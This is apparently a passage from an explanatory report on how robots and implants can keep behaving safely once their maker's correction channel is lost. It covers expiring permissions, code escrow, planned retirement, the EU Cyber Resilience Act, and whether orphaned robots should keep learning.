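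If outages last $m$ days on average and a permission lasts $L$ days, the share of outages long enough for the permission to lapse is $e^{-L/m}$. In the table, $m = 2$, the machine stops when its permission lapses, and the authorising party is assumed to have renewed the permission just before the connection failed. The last two columns apply when the authorising party revokes a behaviour just as the outage begins.

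| Period | Outages that stop the machine | Average days stopped per outage | Average days the revoked behaviour continues | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 37% | 0.74 | 1.26 | 2 days |
| 4 days | 14% | 0.27 | 1.73 | 4 days |
| 7 days | 3% | 0.06 | 1.94 | 7 days |

Extending the permission period from two days to seven almost eliminates unnecessary stops. On average it leaves revoked behaviour in force for only about 16 hours longer, because most outages end within a few days and the revocation then gets through. But if the link is lost permanently or an attacker is blocking it, the behaviour continues for the full week. With a two-day period, collecting a new permission only once a day raises the share of outages that stop the machine from 37% to 48%, because the machine has between one and two days left when an outage starts.

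The right period depends on what a stop costs. Suppose that a day without the machine costs $s$, a day of revoked behaviour costs $h$, and the authorising party issues revocations at an average rate of $r$ a day. After $t$ days of silence, the chance that it has issued at least one is $1 - e^{-rt}$. The machine should keep running while $h(1 - e^{-rt})$ is less than $s$, which gives a period of

$$L^* = -\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1 - \frac{s}{h}\right)$$

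If revocations come once every 500 days on average, and a day of revoked behaviour does 50 times as much harm as a day without the robot, the best period to keep running without contact is about ten days. If losing the robot for a day did ten times as much harm, the best period would be about 112 days. The average length of an outage affects how often the robot stops, but not when running becomes worse than stopping.

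When $s$ is at least as large as $h$, the formula has no solution and the permission should never lapse. A pacemaker's basic pacing is an example, because no pacing is usually worse for a dependent patient than faulty pacing. A single machine can therefore need different periods for different permissions. The care-home robot's permission to lift people might last two days, and its permission to carry drinks might last six months. Its permission to learn might fall somewhere in between.

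Permissions expire both for a machine that works badly and for one that has only lost its maker. If the maker goes bankrupt, the robot's permissions lapse one by one, however well it is working, unless somebody else can renew them.

### Arrangements made beforehand

Most remedies for a lost correction channel need preparation. The one that needs the least is to let the machine roll itself back to an earlier version from a signed list, which can only restore old behaviour.

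Escrow goes further by having the maker deposit its source code with a neutral third party, which hands it over if a stated event occurs. For a learning machine, the deposit must also include the weights and everything else needed for retraining, such as the training and test recordings. Some of those recordings may be of residents in their bedrooms, and privacy law may prevent the maker from depositing them. Deposits also go out of date, so the customer should occasionally pay someone to rebuild the current version from the deposit. Even a complete deposit is useless if the robot rejects software without the maker's signature, so the deposit must also include a spare signing key, preferably under shared control, or a way to install a new one.

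A clause that releases the code when the company files for bankruptcy may be unenforceable, because US bankruptcy law often bars enforcement of contract terms triggered only by the filing. A clause that releases the code after, for instance, 90 days without support may hold up better, and it also covers a company that abandons a product while staying in business.

A named successor is a company that has agreed to take over. Having one saves months of searching, but the successor may fail too, as Moxie's did. It may also refuse to take over if it would become liable for robots it didn't build. Releasing everything to the owners avoids reliance on one company and lets volunteers help, but attackers can also read the code, and few care homes could test a change to it.

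All of these arrangements are more useful if money is set aside for them. Suppose fixing security faults and running a server costs €300,000 a year. Five years of support then costs €1.5 million, or €150 per robot if the maker sells 10,000 and collects the money at sale. If it sells only 500, the charge is €3,000 per robot. Start-ups with small fleets are perhaps the most likely to fail, and their customers would find this charge hardest to afford. The maker would also have to keep the money in a separate trust, because its creditors could otherwise claim it.

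The last possibility is to retire the machine on a planned date. In 2017, NASA steered its Cassini probe into Saturn while it still had enough fuel to steer, so that it couldn't later hit a moon that might support life. A care-home robot could stop lifting people on a date known at purchase and leave service a year later, giving the home time to arrange something else. Some robots will then be scrapped while they still work well. Retiring an implant is harder, since removing it may require an operation and leaving it in but switched off may deprive the patient of treatment.

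### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the main European law on how long makers of connected products must support them. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and faults that attackers are exploiting, including in products already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026). The timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* still has some technical standards due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main rules begin, so companies will have little time to adapt to them.

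The maker must set a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. When they buy, customers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. The European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 confirms that the period should follow expected use, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A maker whose robots typically last 12 years therefore can't choose a five-year support period.

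However, "support" here means only dealing with vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. If the care-home robot no longer understands a resident's quiet "yes", no attacker is involved, so the Act doesn't require the maker to retrain it. The Act does help a little by requiring makers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A home that is happy with its robot's behaviour could install a security patch without also accepting a new model.

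A maker that is closing and can no longer comply must tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. It doesn't have to name a successor, fund further support or hand over its code. According to the Act's preamble, makers should consider releasing the source code when support ends, either to a company that will continue the work or to the public, but they don't have to release it. The support period therefore protects customers if a maker loses interest, but hardly protects them if it runs out of money. The promise to keep updates available for ten years has the same weakness, because someone has to pay for the server that hosts them.

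Anyone who takes over abandoned products may also acquire duties. Orrick explains that a person who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer under the Act. If the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product, this applies only to the modified parts. A company that gave old robots a lifting skill and resold them could easily fall under this rule. A company that only closed security holes normally wouldn't, because an update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose doesn't count as substantial. Volunteers who publish free replacement software, as the OpenMoxie project did, would probably avoid most duties unless they made money from it in another way.

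The Act excludes medical devices, road vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules, certified aviation products, marine equipment and products made solely for defence. Other rules cover the security of most of these, but the Act's duty to provide at least five years of support doesn't apply to implants, cars and aircraft, where losing the channel for corrections can be most dangerous. A care-home robot would be covered unless it counted as a medical device.

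### Forbid learning or permit it?

People disagree about whether losing the correction channel is a reason to forbid learning in the field or to allow it. Those who would forbid it argue that nobody can now revoke a bad change or send a better version, so a fault that would have lasted a week may last for years. Eide and Holt allow a robot that learns on site less autonomy than a frozen one even when its operator is present, and losing the maker's help is no reason to relax that limit. Learning can also make a later rescue harder, because a successor that took over 500 robots might have to test 500 versions instead of one.

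The case for letting a robot learn after it loses its correction channel is that learning may then be its only way to adapt. While the channel works, the robot has little need to learn alone, because the maker can correct drift. Nguyen and colleagues argue that updating all the models in a humanoid by hand is impractical even under normal conditions, and an abandoned robot doesn't get even manual updates. Forbidding it to learn then means accepting a slow decline that harms the people who rely on it.

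The earlier comparison of a frozen and a learning robot, which used invented values for drift and faulty updates over 12 months, helps show where the disagreement lies. If the maker also sends the frozen robot a monthly update that removes all its drift, its total harm falls from 1.44 to 0.12.

| | Frozen robot | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, and the maker rolls back faults after a month | 0.12 | 0.46 |
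| No channel, but local staff roll back faults after a month | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| No channel and no rollback | 1.44 | 2.88 |

While authorised corrections can still reach a machine, it is better to freeze its learning. If the correction channel is lost, it is better to let the machine learn, provided the maker has installed a rollback that works without the channel and someone on the spot will notice when to use it. Otherwise, freezing is still better.

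The totals again leave out single catastrophic errors, which is a good reason to treat different kinds of learning differently. An orphaned care-home robot might reasonably keep adapting its speech recogniser to a resident's voice, since a carer will probably notice if it gets worse and can restore the old version, but it should not experiment with new ways of lifting the resident. If an orphaned machine has no local rollback, it is safer to turn learning off and plan to replace the machine.

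The staff also need to know that the rollback works. They can test it by restoring an old version while the maker is still in business and can help if the robot doesn't restart.
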